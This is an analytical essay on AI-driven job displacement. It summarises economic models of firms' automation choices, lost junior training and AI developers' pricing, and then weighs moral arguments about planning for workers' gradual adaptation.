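In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argued that because displaced workers are also customers, competing firms can automate so much that they damage their own sales, even when every firm foresees the damage.

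Seven identical firms supply a market and pay each worker $60,000. AI can do a worker's job for $18,000, so a firm saves $42,000 on each job it automates. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost wage through benefits or a new job, which leaves a loss of another $42,000. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so each layoff removes $21,000 of sales. The firms share that loss equally. The firm that made the cut loses $3,000, and its six rivals lose $18,000 between them. (The wage is invented, but the proportions are those Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in an illustration.)

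Some jobs are harder to automate than others. The cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from $0 for the easiest job to $60,000 for the hardest. A firm acting alone keeps automating until that cost reaches $39,000, which is its saving minus its own lost sales, and so automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $21,000 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

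| | Each firm decides alone | The seven decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit per original job, compared with no automation | $975 | $3,675 |
| Average income per original worker | $32,700 | $45,300 |

Owners and workers are both worse off when each firm decides alone how much to automate. Firms that foresee this still automate 65%, because that is the most profitable choice whatever their rivals do. More competitors make the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own automation. A monopolist would choose the joint optimum. Better AI also widens the gap between what competing firms choose and that optimum. If AI lets a firm produce more, each firm automates further to win customers from the others, but none gains any customers when they all do it.

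Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of several remedies would close this gap. Their formulas give these results for the seven firms.

| Remedy | Share automated when firms decide alone | Best share for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining or wage insurance that replaces 60% of lost pay | 67% | 50% |
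| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of $18,000 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income reaches customers whether or not a firm automates, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice. A profit tax takes the same percentage of the profit from every plan, so the most profitable plan before tax is still the most profitable afterwards. Sharing profits with workers restores some of the lost spending, but much of that spending goes to rivals, and no firm would do it voluntarily. An agreement between firms to limit automation is hard to sustain because each firm earns more by breaking it, and the others can't easily see how much work it has automated. The automation tax works because it charges each firm the $18,000 its layoff costs the others.

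This rejection is limited. Retraining cuts the gap from 30 percentage points to 17, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend funding it with revenue from the tax. They accept that a basic income would raise living standards, and they warn that if only one country taxed automation, it might drive automation abroad. Deciding whom to tax would also be difficult. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts job displacement among AI's externalities, lists how to define AI firms and activities as a persistent question.

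The result depends on how much workers and owners spend in the market. The example assumes that workers spend half their pay on insurance, which nobody does, and that owners spend nothing on it. If workers spent 5%, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to three. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs at insurers also hurt restaurants and car makers. They also show that spending by owners narrows the gap without closing it. If owners spent half their profits in the market, the seven firms would still automate 61% of jobs. But the model leaves out the central bank, which can often replace lost spending across a whole economy by cutting interest rates.

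It also leaves out a gain to customers from outside the industry. In the basic version, firms make and sell the same amount however much they automate, so weaker spending only lowers prices. Those customers then pay less for the same goods, which offsets part of the firms' losses. Workers are still worse off, because their average income falls by more than prices do.

If this trap were already operating on a large scale, profits should be falling as layoffs spread. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement hasn't been large or fast enough to produce that pattern, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly enough. With American unemployment at 4%, their model is a warning about what could happen rather than evidence that it has begun.

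### Junior work as training

A junior lawyer who reviews contracts also learns how to advise clients. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, examines what happens when software takes over such work. In its model, workers learn faster when there are more tasks for people to do, and they become managers once they have enough skill. Managers then use the same software to create new tasks, such as new products.

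Suppose AI takes over 40 of an occupation's 100 tasks. If managers with better tools add 10 new tasks for people, juniors have 70 to learn from and learn 30% more slowly than before. If managers add 60, juniors have 120 and learn faster.

Employers ignore this effect because the skills are useful throughout the industry. An insurer that keeps junior work for trainees pays the full cost, but other insurers may later hire the people it trained. A trainee could offer to work for less in return for the experience, but one trainee's pay cut won't change the plans of a firm that hires hundreds.

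When learning on the job matters enough, the same price of AI can lead to two different long-run outcomes. In the better one, juniors keep much of the work and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next juniors. In the worse one, firms automate most junior work, and managers have little experience and create few new tasks. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the better outcome and slows it in the worse one. At the extreme, learning stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". People starting work are much worse off in the trap, but firms earn about the same profits either way, so they could not detect it from their accounts.

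A general tax on AI could backfire here because it would also make AI more expensive for managers who use it to create work. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones at the same rate. This is harder to administer than a tax on robots, since an insurer may use the same AI subscription both to automate tasks and to create them.

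Other economists doubt that trainees are so powerless. Afrouzi and colleagues discuss a rival model by Garicano and Rayo in which an expert and a novice bargain with each other, so training continues whenever it is worth more than it costs. That seems to describe a small law firm well but a large insurer's claims department poorly. The assumption that people learn only from tasks they do themselves is more doubtful, because AI might also teach. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that supports the assumption, in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer skills, but software designed for teaching might do better.

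Slowing automation may not be the right response even if it disrupts training. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) finds that automating junior tasks lowers long-run output when the technology is barely good enough for firms to adopt, but raises output and welfare when the technology is productive enough, despite the lost experience.

Afrouzi and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration, so they do not estimate the best speed for AI automation. They also cannot tell which outcome the economy is heading for. The fall in hiring of young people is consistent with the worse outcome, but also with a weak labour market.

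### When no government acts

Without a tax on automation, an employer that slows down bears the cost itself. If one of the seven firms stopped automating at 35% while the others went on to 65%, it would lose $1,725 per original job instead of gaining $975. Each of its six rivals would gain $900 per job from the sales its restraint preserved. Their combined gain of $5,400 would be twice what the firm gave up, and the firm would receive none of it.

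Employers are more likely to succeed in protecting training if they act together. In the model of junior work, the better outcome sustains itself once an industry reaches it, and firms earn about as much as they do in the worse one. An industry-wide commitment to keep trainee posts might therefore need to last only until enough skilled managers had been trained, though Afrouzi and colleagues don't model how an industry would move from one outcome to the other.

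An employer can also address the borrowing problem directly with severance pay, which gives the clerk money in the years when she can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could require firms that automate to provide it, but an insurer can offer it without a law. A developer could also finance loans that displaced workers repay once they are earning again.

A tax on AI deters the least valuable uses and raises money. If developers instead release AI more slowly, they also block the most valuable uses, without raising any money. In the example of 1,000 jobs, withholding the software for a year would save every job for that year, at an average cost of $10,000 each instead of $500. Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technological progress in the case of routine jobs, even when the government imposed no tax, and with the best tax in place, faster progress always helps.

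Their finding may not hold for AI. In their model, faster progress without a tax is more likely to be good when workers change jobs quickly, displaced workers' living standards don't fall far behind other people's, and the technology improves slowly at first. AI may meet none of these conditions. If so, a long delay could do more good than harm, but nobody has yet calculated this.

A developer can come closer to the effect of a tax by raising its price, which, like a tax, deters the least valuable uses first. The developer would keep the revenue, however, instead of the government. These models don't address whether a company has any moral right to set the pace of automation for everyone else.

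## An economic model of a socially minded AI developer

Most economists who study the speed of automation advise governments, but developers also affect that speed through their prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what a company that means what it says about benefiting humanity should charge for AI that replaces workers. They conclude that it should usually charge less than the most profitable price, even though cheaper AI lowers the wages of the workers it competes with. The exception is the period just after release, when a company that also cares about stable jobs has a reason to keep its price up.

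Pascual Restrepo discloses in the paper that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The conclusion isn't obviously convenient for Anthropic, since it implies that the company should give up profit on each sale. But it also favours selling AI widely, and Lehr and Restrepo use it to argue against taxing AI when its makers have a lot of market power. Anyone can check the mathematics, so any bias is more likely to be in the assumptions.

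### Lerner's rule and the number that replaces 1

When a company without competitors raises its price, it loses some customers and earns more from the rest. Lerner's rule gives the price at which these two effects balance:

(P − MC) ÷ P = 1 ÷ e

P is the price, MC is marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose it costs a developer $30,000 to run software that does a year of a clerk's work, and e is 3. The most profitable price is $45,000, because the $15,000 margin is then 1/e, or a third, of the price. The markup over cost is 50%.

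Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number, M, that reflects everything the company cares about:

(P − MC) ÷ P = M ÷ e

If M is 0.5, the price falls to $36,000. If M is 0, the company sells at cost. If M is 1.5, the price is $60,000, so an insurer that pays its clerks $60,000 saves nothing by switching.

Four aims determine M. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

M = 1 − μ + μ × D × (n ÷ q) + λ × S × (n ÷ q)

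The 1 is the profit motive, and a company with no other aim follows Lerner's original rule.

The −μ term accounts for efficiency. At a price of $45,000, some customers who would pay $35,000 go without software that costs only $30,000 to run, so they and the company both miss a possible gain. A company that cares about the public therefore lowers its price. Lehr and Restrepo set μ at 0.5 for such a company, meaning it would give up $1 of profit to make households $2 better off.

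D, for distribution, is how much more a dollar is worth to the affected workers than to the average household. It is positive if the workers are poor, which raises the price, and negative if they are rich.

S is labour-market stability. It measures wage cuts relative to what the affected people earn, so a given cut counts for more when workers are low-paid. The weight λ is how much the company cares about S. The company counts every fall below the old wage as a harm, even if the worker gains as a customer from lower prices. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that it might do so because it thinks such losses are unfair, or because it wants to avoid public discontent, so this part of the formula could describe a company with either motive.

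Finally, n ÷ q is the amount of work people still do in the occupation divided by the amount AI does. It multiplies both terms that concern workers, so those terms shrink as AI spreads and as people leave the occupation. With an elasticity of 3, a 1% increase in AI use lowers the occupation's wage by at most a third of 1%, however much AI is already in use. But the benefit to customers and the developer from that extra 1% grows with the amount of AI in use. Once AI does most of the work, the gains to customers and the developer outweigh the workers' losses.

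### Prices for 525 occupations

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American occupations, using census survey data from 2017–2021. For each occupation, they imagined that a single developer had built an AI able to do the work at half the cost of a person. They assumed an elasticity of 3 and that 4% of the workers move to other occupations each year. They calculated the markups that five kinds of developer would choose.

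| Company's aims | Paper's name for it | Markup on release | Markup after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Profit-maximiser | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency | Utilitarian | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit, efficiency and distribution | Welfarist | 14–15% | About 20% |
| Profit and stability | Conservative | Above the profit-maximiser's, most of all for low-paid jobs | About 50% |
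| All four | Multi-objective | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

The profit-maximising company starts at 32% instead of 50% because its software competes with people who can do the same work. As those people leave the occupation, the company raises its price. In low-paid jobs, a company with all four aims lowers its price over time, starting at 33% and falling to 20%. On the day of release, both companies charge about the same for software that replaces cashiers.

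This is a very mild form of gradual adaptation. As in Lehr and Restrepo's earlier model, people who compete with the AI earn only what employers pay for it. If the software costs half the old wage, a 33% markup brings its price to 66.5% of that wage. So even the company with all four aims lets cashiers' pay fall by a third immediately, and later price cuts lower it only to 60% of the old wage. If 4% of the remaining cashiers left each year, half would still be in the occupation after 17 years.

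### The insurance clerk's wage

A calculation for a single occupation shows who gains and who loses. Take the insurance clerk and set the old wage at 1, the number of clerks at 1 and the running cost of the AI at 0.5. Let w be the new price of a clerk's work, which is also the new wage, and q the amount of work AI does. Two of the paper's equations then determine the outcome on the day of release. Customers' demand gives

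1 + q = 1 ÷ w³

and the modified rule, for a company that cares about profit and perhaps efficiency, gives

1 − 0.5 ÷ w = (1 − μ) × q ÷ (1 + q) ÷ 3

For the profit-maximiser, μ is 0 and the two equations combine into w⁴ + 2w = 1.5, so w is about 0.66. For the efficiency-minded company, μ is 0.5 and they combine into w⁴ + 5w = 3, so w is about 0.58. The markups are 31% and 16%, each within about a percentage point of the paper's figures. The table converts the results into dollars for a clerk who earned $60,000.

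| | Before AI | Profit-maximiser | Efficiency-minded company | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a year's work, and the clerk's wage | $60,000 | $39,400 | $34,700 | $30,000 |
| Amount of work done, compared with before | 1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Developer's profit per original clerk | $0 | $23,800 | $19,500 | $0 |

The company with the broader aim cuts the clerk's wage by about a further $4,750 because customers gain about $20,400 per original clerk from the lower price, while the developer gives up about $4,300. A company can therefore keep a promise to benefit humanity and still leave a clerk worse off, because the combined gain of many customers outweighs her loss. The customers could compensate her four times over, but nothing in the model makes them do it.

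These large gains depend on customers buying far more when the price falls. With a profit-maximising developer, the price of claims work falls by a third and the amount of work rises to 3.5 times its old level. Demand might grow that much for translation or illustration, but this is hard to imagine for insurance claims, since lowering the price of handling claims doesn't increase the number of car accidents.

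Lehr and Restrepo chose 3 because economists commonly use it for similar but not identical products. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 for business use of AI models, based on daily price changes at the companies that run them. This is only an indirect test, because the study measured purchases of AI rather than claims work, over days rather than years. But if the elasticity in the clerk's case were 1.1, customers would gain only about $8,400 from the efficiency-minded company's lower price, and clerks would lose about $5,300. The lower price would still be better overall, but by much less.

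Lehr and Restrepo also consider more capable software, which does the work at 20% of the cost of a person, and find that concern for workers then has even less influence on the best price. By the same equations, the clerk's wage falls to about $17,800 under the profit-maximiser and $14,400 under the efficiency-minded company. Stability matters least to the price when the clerk has lost most of her income, because the formula only weighs the effect of charging slightly more. By then, a 10% higher price would add less than $2,000 to a clerk's wage and would raise costs for a huge number of customers. The company would do better to help clerks in some other way, such as giving them part of its profit, but the model doesn't include that option.

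### Why the answer differs from the case for a tax

In an earlier paper, Lehr and Restrepo recommended a temporary tax on automation, which would raise the price of AI. Their new conclusion appears to reverse that recommendation because the two papers assume different markets.

In the earlier model, competition kept the price of technology down to its cost, so a small tax did little damage. But a monopolist's higher price already deters many valuable uses. When the profit-maximiser charges $39,400 for software that costs $30,000, it turns away customers who would pay $39,000, and each lost sale forgoes $9,000 of value. A tax would cause more of these losses. The monopoly price also already protects clerks, whose pay would otherwise fall to $30,000.

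The argument against a tax is therefore weaker when the developer has less market power. It also holds only if the government can't do something better, such as forcing the monopolist to lower its price and then taxing customers' gains to help the clerks.

### Why distribution counts for little

In the paper's results, a company that cares about inequality adds only a tenth of a percentage point to its markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers.

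Part of the explanation is that low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. Cashiering is among the lowest-paid 5% of occupations, but a cashier may be a student living with parents or the partner of someone with a good salary. On average, cashiers' households are at the 42nd percentile of income, while economists' are at the 90th. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so a fall in cashiers' wages doesn't affect them. Redistributing income away from highly paid occupations therefore does more for equality than protecting badly paid ones.

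The company's mild preferences also contribute. Lehr and Restrepo used weights that other researchers had inferred from how progressive American taxes are. With those weights, the company would give up $1 of profit to raise incomes by $1.90 at the bottom of the distribution, $2 on average, or $3 at the top. It therefore values a dollar for the poorest household only about 5% more than a dollar for the average one. Many people who care about poverty would consider that far too little.

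To test this, Lehr and Restrepo made the company's concern for inequality ten times as strong in their model. Markups on AI for the lowest-paid jobs rose by only about one percentage point. Markups for the highest-paid jobs fell by half, and the company sold 20% more AI for those jobs. So a strongly egalitarian developer would automate economists' work faster, but cashiers' work only slightly more slowly.

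However, these averages don't reflect the situation of a cashier who supports a family alone, whose household may fall far down the income distribution when her pay drops by a third. The stability term accounts for some of this because it measures losses relative to income, which is why it raises the markup for low-paid jobs much more than the distribution term does.

Using the early estimates of which tasks language models could speed up, Lehr and Restrepo also found that the occupations most exposed to AI aren't unusual, since exposed jobs are spread across the income distribution. The small role of distribution therefore doesn't result from including plumbers and roofers, whose work AI can't yet do.

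### Competition among developers

The recommendation to cut prices applies to a monopolist, and the market for AI doesn't look like a monopoly. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers at the frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it, but says these firms face strong pressure from new models. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses can choose among hundreds of models, typically kept its lead for only a few months.

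Prices have fallen accordingly. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $1.20 per million output tokens. Woolf (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese rival. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

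Lehr and Restrepo extend their model to several identical developers. Competition divides the first part of M, 1 − μ, by the number of developers, but doesn't change the distribution and stability parts. If two developers care only about profit, the first part is 1 ÷ 2, the same as for a single company with μ at 0.5. In the clerk's case, they charge the same price as that company would, about 0.58 of the old wage.

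Outsiders therefore can't tell from a low price whether a developer is pursuing its mission or defending its market share. The 2026 price cuts benefit customers either way, but they aren't evidence of social responsibility.

With eight identical profit-maximisers, the same calculation gives a markup of 3.7% and a clerk's wage of about $31,100. Customers already have nearly all the AI that is worth its cost, so cutting the price further would gain little. The harm to workers is just as large, so the reasons for caution become a company's main reasons to depart from the market price. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge this, and it substantially weakens their main advice if the market stays competitive.

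They also calculate the markups a government would choose if it controlled the supply of AI and had no other way to help anyone. It would charge about 7% on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1% on AI that replaces the highest-paid. These markups can also be read as tax rates in a perfectly competitive market. By that standard, a 3.7% markup makes AI slightly too cheap where it replaces cashiers and slightly too expensive where it replaces economists.

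The 7% may be much too low. Lehr and Restrepo say that this government cares equally about welfare and stability, as their company with all four aims does. But the company values a dollar of profit twice as much as a dollar for the average household, while the government values them the same, so stability should carry twice as much weight against money for the government. Working backwards from the company's 33% markup with the paper's formula implies that such a government would probably keep AI out of the lowest-paid jobs altogether at first. The 7% fits a government that gives stability half that weight. This calculation uses rounded figures, but if it is right, the paper understates the case for caution in low-paid work.

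Competition also makes caution harder for a single developer. The extension assumes that all developers share the same aims and hold back together. If only one raises its price, its customers can leave. In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a software firm, and OpenAI's handled 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed as OpenAI undercut Anthropic on price.

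Switching isn't always easy. Demirer and colleagues found that freely available models cost about 90% less than proprietary ones of similar measured intelligence, yet accounted for less than 30% of use. More than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month. Developers evidently keep some power over their prices, so the real market lies somewhere between the monopoly in the main model and eight identical rivals. Outsiders don't know the exact markups because the companies don't publish what each model costs to run.

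### Safety nets and where the profits go

A company has less reason to hold back if the government already protects people whose pay falls. Suppose the $60,000 clerk pays 20% of her income in tax, keeping $48,000, but pays 40% on the last $6,000 of her salary. If her salary drops by $6,000, her tax bill drops by $2,400, so she loses $3,600. The 10% pay cut reduces her take-home income by 7.5%, compared with 10% under a flat tax.

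Lehr and Restrepo show that progressive taxes weaken the distribution and stability terms in this way, and that both terms vanish if the state redistributes everything. By the same reasoning, a developer should be more cautious in a country with a weak safety net. This is awkward for companies that sell the same product everywhere, since a price that suits Denmark may be too low for a country where a displaced call-centre worker gets no state support.

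However, a high price protects workers only if it leads employers to keep them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a case where it doesn't. A country imports its AI, so the developer's profits go abroad, and each firm either adopts the technology or keeps its workers. Suppose insurers have replaced their $60,000 clerks with software at $12,000, and the developer then raises the price to $20,000. No insurer will rehire a clerk to avoid an $8,000 increase, but insurance may become more expensive. If it does, a former clerk who now earns less in another job also pays more for what she buys, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

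In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a higher price for AI always raises workers' pay, because people and AI go on competing for the same work. That assumption fits an occupation in the middle of automation better than one where employers have already stopped hiring people, so a developer can't assume that charging more will help workers. A developer that wanted to protect clerks through its prices would have to do it early, before insurers reorganised their claims departments around the software.

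Athey and Scott Morton also find that a monopolist would charge both a per-use price and a fixed access fee, and would raise one if the other were capped. A developer that advertises cheap tokens may therefore be making up the lost revenue through subscriptions.

### One occupation at a time

The company with all four aims sets a markup of 33% on AI for low-paid jobs and 15% on AI for high-paid ones. Developers would struggle to vary markups this way because they sell general-purpose models by the token. An insurer pays the same price per token whether the model replaces a clerk or an actuary. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper by researchers at the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that a provider doesn't need to know what tasks its customers perform, only how many tokens they are likely to use. A developer could still sell a specialised claims agent at a higher price, but insurers will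 buy the general model instead if it can do the same work.

The distinction between replacing workers and making something new may be easier to apply. Lehr and Restrepo consider AI that creates products people could never have made, such as new proteins for medical laboratories. No worker loses wages, so the distribution and stability terms disappear and a socially minded company should price close to cost. A developer could offer its scientific tools cheaply and be more careful with products designed to take over whole jobs.

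The exercise also automates each occupation separately, which overstates displaced workers' prospects in other jobs. In the exercise, 4% of clerks move each year to another occupation, where AI isn't lowering pay. If AI can also do the work of paralegals, bookkeepers and travel agents, the clerk may move into a job whose wage is about to fall too. Lehr and Restrepo's general formula allows AI in one occupation to affect wages in others, but their calculations leave this out.

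Restrepo has studied the more extreme possibility in another paper, which Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe in *Discussion*. In that paper, AI can make economic growth depend on computing power instead of human labour. Workers in such an economy could not escape AI by changing occupation, so the reasons for caution would not weaken just because people had time to move. The advice in *Price of Intelligence* is therefore most convincing for narrow tools and least convincing for the general-purpose systems that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to build.

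The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so when AI halves the cost of claims work, clerks accept lower pay or gradually leave. Real insurers seldom cut salaries by a third. They are more likely to dismiss some clerks and keep the others at close to their old pay, which concentrates the loss on fewer people. The timing of a worker's loss doesn't matter in the model either, because a dollar is worth the same to her in a bad year as in a good one. This assumption leaves out the borrowing problem that led Beraja and Zorzi to recommend slower automation. Adding unemployment or the borrowing problem to the model would probably strengthen the case for a high price at first, though nobody has calculated by how much.

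Lehr and Restrepo limit their conclusion to AI that is well aligned or too narrow to threaten humanity. The companies don't claim that their future models will be either, and Anthropic's prospectus lists human extinction among its risks. If a model might be dangerous, selling as much of it as possible at close to cost could be a serious mistake, even if doing so lowered the price of insurance.

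## Moral arguments over planning for workers' gradual adaptation

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a company weighs workers' losses only if it has already decided to care about them. Whether it ought to care is a moral question that economics can't settle. The simplest argument that it should care has four premises.

1. The developer foresees that its product will cost many people their livelihood.
2. Time and preparation would reduce their loss.
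3. The developer can affect the pace of change or pay for preparation.
4. Whoever knowingly causes serious, avoidable loss for gain should reduce it.

Therefore, the developer should plan for workers' gradual adaptation.

Planning could mean giving early notice of what a product will do, paying for retraining, or releasing the product in stages. A developer could do any of these without promising that insurers will always employ claims clerks. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise.

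### Uncertain forecasts

Forecasts of mass job loss have a poor record. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 of reading every day that computers "will soon be able to take over our jobs". Rehak also argues that projecting from past data can work for the weather but not for societies, because they don't obey physical laws. He cites crime-prediction software that in some cases was right less than 1% of the time. Economists who forecast employment in 2030 face a similar difficulty.

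But this counts equally against confident reassurance, since people who expect new jobs to appear are also projecting from the past. A duty to take care doesn't usually depend on certainty, either. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding who was to blame for a barge that had broken loose and sunk, proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the probability of that harm:

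B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI soon displaces 5 million Americans. A clerk whose income falls from $60,000 a year to $30,000 for two years loses $60,000. Across 5 million people, that is $300 billion, so the expected loss is $30 billion. If preparation could prevent a tenth of that expected loss, it would be worth spending up to $3 billion. Anthropic's two commitments of June 2026 came to $350 million. The inputs to the $3 billion estimate are invented, and no single developer would owe the whole sum, but someone can evidently think mass displacement unlikely and still think current preparations too small.

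Whether a developer's leaders can reject the first premise in good faith also depends on what they believe. Jensen Huang can, because he thinks AI won't change the number of jobs, though he could still be at fault if he formed that belief carelessly. Amodei would have to withdraw his own forecast to reject the premise. Mechanize's founders would find it even harder to reject, since they write in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive.

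### Mechanize's case for speed

Mechanize's founders accept that wages will collapse, but they think delay would make people worse off. They argue that most people will live far better on income from investments, property and government payments than they now do on wages. They compare the change to the end of child labour, when machines made families rich enough to manage without their children's earnings, and governments then built schools and banned the work. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. The founders calculate that if automation made the American economy ten times larger, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

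The sum is affordable on their assumptions, since covering about 270 million adults would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, an eighth of an economy ten times today's size. But ending child labour and building the welfare state both took generations, which supports the premise that adaptation takes time. A pension that Congress might enact in 2040 wouldn't help a clerk who loses her job in 2028 pay her rent in the meantime.

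Barnett and colleagues also use Qatar as an example of what the future could look like. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens receive generous benefits. In the analogy, machines represent the migrants and all of humanity represents the citizens. But Qatar is also a rich state that excludes most of its residents from those benefits. A displaced call-centre worker in Manila has no vote in the country that taxes the AI company. The founders limit their reassurance to citizens of rich democracies and admit that people who own almost nothing might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve".

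Even citizens of rich democracies might not keep such benefits indefinitely. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects welfare programmes to survive full automation at first, out of habit and shared values, and then to erode. Today, most taxpayers can imagine losing their own jobs, and workers can strike. Once a few owners produce everything without workers, they may question why they should support everyone else, who will have lost the means to object. Leicht cites the American cuts in foreign aid as evidence that governments will cut even small, useful payments to people without leverage. The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, goes further and worries that people could end up with little control over the resources they need to survive. Both scenarios require AI to do nearly all work, which Leicht doesn't expect for the foreseeable future. But if they are possible,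 preparation would have to include not only money but also ways for people without jobs to keep some power.

The most serious objection to delaying automation concerns medicine. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths, and no plausible benefit to workers such as claims clerks could justify that.

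The objection works only if delaying office software also delays cures. A developer can offer its models to biologists while holding back a claims agent, though this is harder if both products run on the same general model and the agent's revenue pays for the research. Drug discovery is also only one part of developing a cure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the argument that clinical trials, which take years, hold back cures more than discovery does. They agree that trials are a bottleneck and want to make testing faster. If they are right, a one-year delay in AI might delay many cures by much less than a year.

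A company could also pay workers instead of delaying automation. Suppose an insurer could replace a clerk who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $12,000 a year. If it waits a year, the clerk earns her salary and the insurer forgoes $48,000 in savings. If it automates at once and gives her those savings, she gets $48,000 and a year free to retrain. The insurer is no worse off than if it had waited, and it has the software a year sooner. Many clerks would prefer the second arrangement. Mechanize's argument is therefore a good reason to choose paid preparation over delay when somebody will pay for it, but otherwise delay may be the only protection the clerk can get.

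### Whether one developer's restraint changes anything

According to the replaceability argument, one developer's restraint is pointless because another would build the same thing. Mechanize's founders defend an extreme version, in which technologies are discoveries that arrive once conditions are right, whoever makes them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The founders conclude that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable, and that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution" or wait for others to begin it.

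Mechanize's founders undermine their case against planning by using the word "hasten." If Mechanize can speed up automation, its restraint would also affect the pace. Barnett and colleagues even say that barriers can delay a technology, though not prevent it. Workers who want gradual adaptation are asking only for delay or preparation, so they could accept everything the founders say about the eventual outcome.

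Critics dispute the claim that automation is inevitable. Kulveit objects that the claim leaves no room for people to get better at acting together, and Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that societies can develop some technologies ahead of others. The founders say governments could restrict nuclear power, the most obvious counterexample, because coal and gas did the same job at nearly the same cost. By that test, office automation looks hard to stop, since the alternative to $12,000 software is a $60,000 clerk. The critics make a stronger case that people can influence when automation happens.

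Replaceability is also a matter of degree. Suppose a developer's claims agent would displace 100,000 clerks in its first year, earning the developer $1,320 in profit per clerk displaced. If the developer waits a year and rivals displace 80% of those clerks instead, the other 20,000 keep their jobs for another year. The developer gives up $132 million, or $6,600 for each clerk who keeps a job. If rivals would displace 99%, the cost rises to $132,000 per clerk, and the developer would do far better to give the clerks money. This calculation omits the savings insurers would forgo and the customers the developer would permanently lose, so it doesn't establish that the developer should wait. But it shows that "somebody else would do it" is an incomplete argument unless the speaker says how soon and for how many customers.

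Competition is a much weaker argument against paying to prepare workers. If one company cancels a retraining trial, there is no reason to expect a rival to pay for it instead. Competition limits how much a company can spend on preparation, but it doesn't make the spending useless.

Some developers use a different version, in which a careful company should build AI because a careless one would otherwise take its place. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in weapons research that a keener chemist will take if he refuses. Williams thought that counting only the outcomes ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Even if only outcomes count, a company that justifies its existence by being better than its replacement must actually be better, and two developers that sell the same agent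 on the same day at the same price are equally bad for a clerk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company's good example can spread, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This could help protect workers too, if engineers began to choose employers by how they treat displaced workers, such as insurance clerks. But Amodei is the only source for the effect on rivals, and people who join Anthropic for its safety research may care less about severance pay for those clerks.

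### Institutions and the speed of adoption

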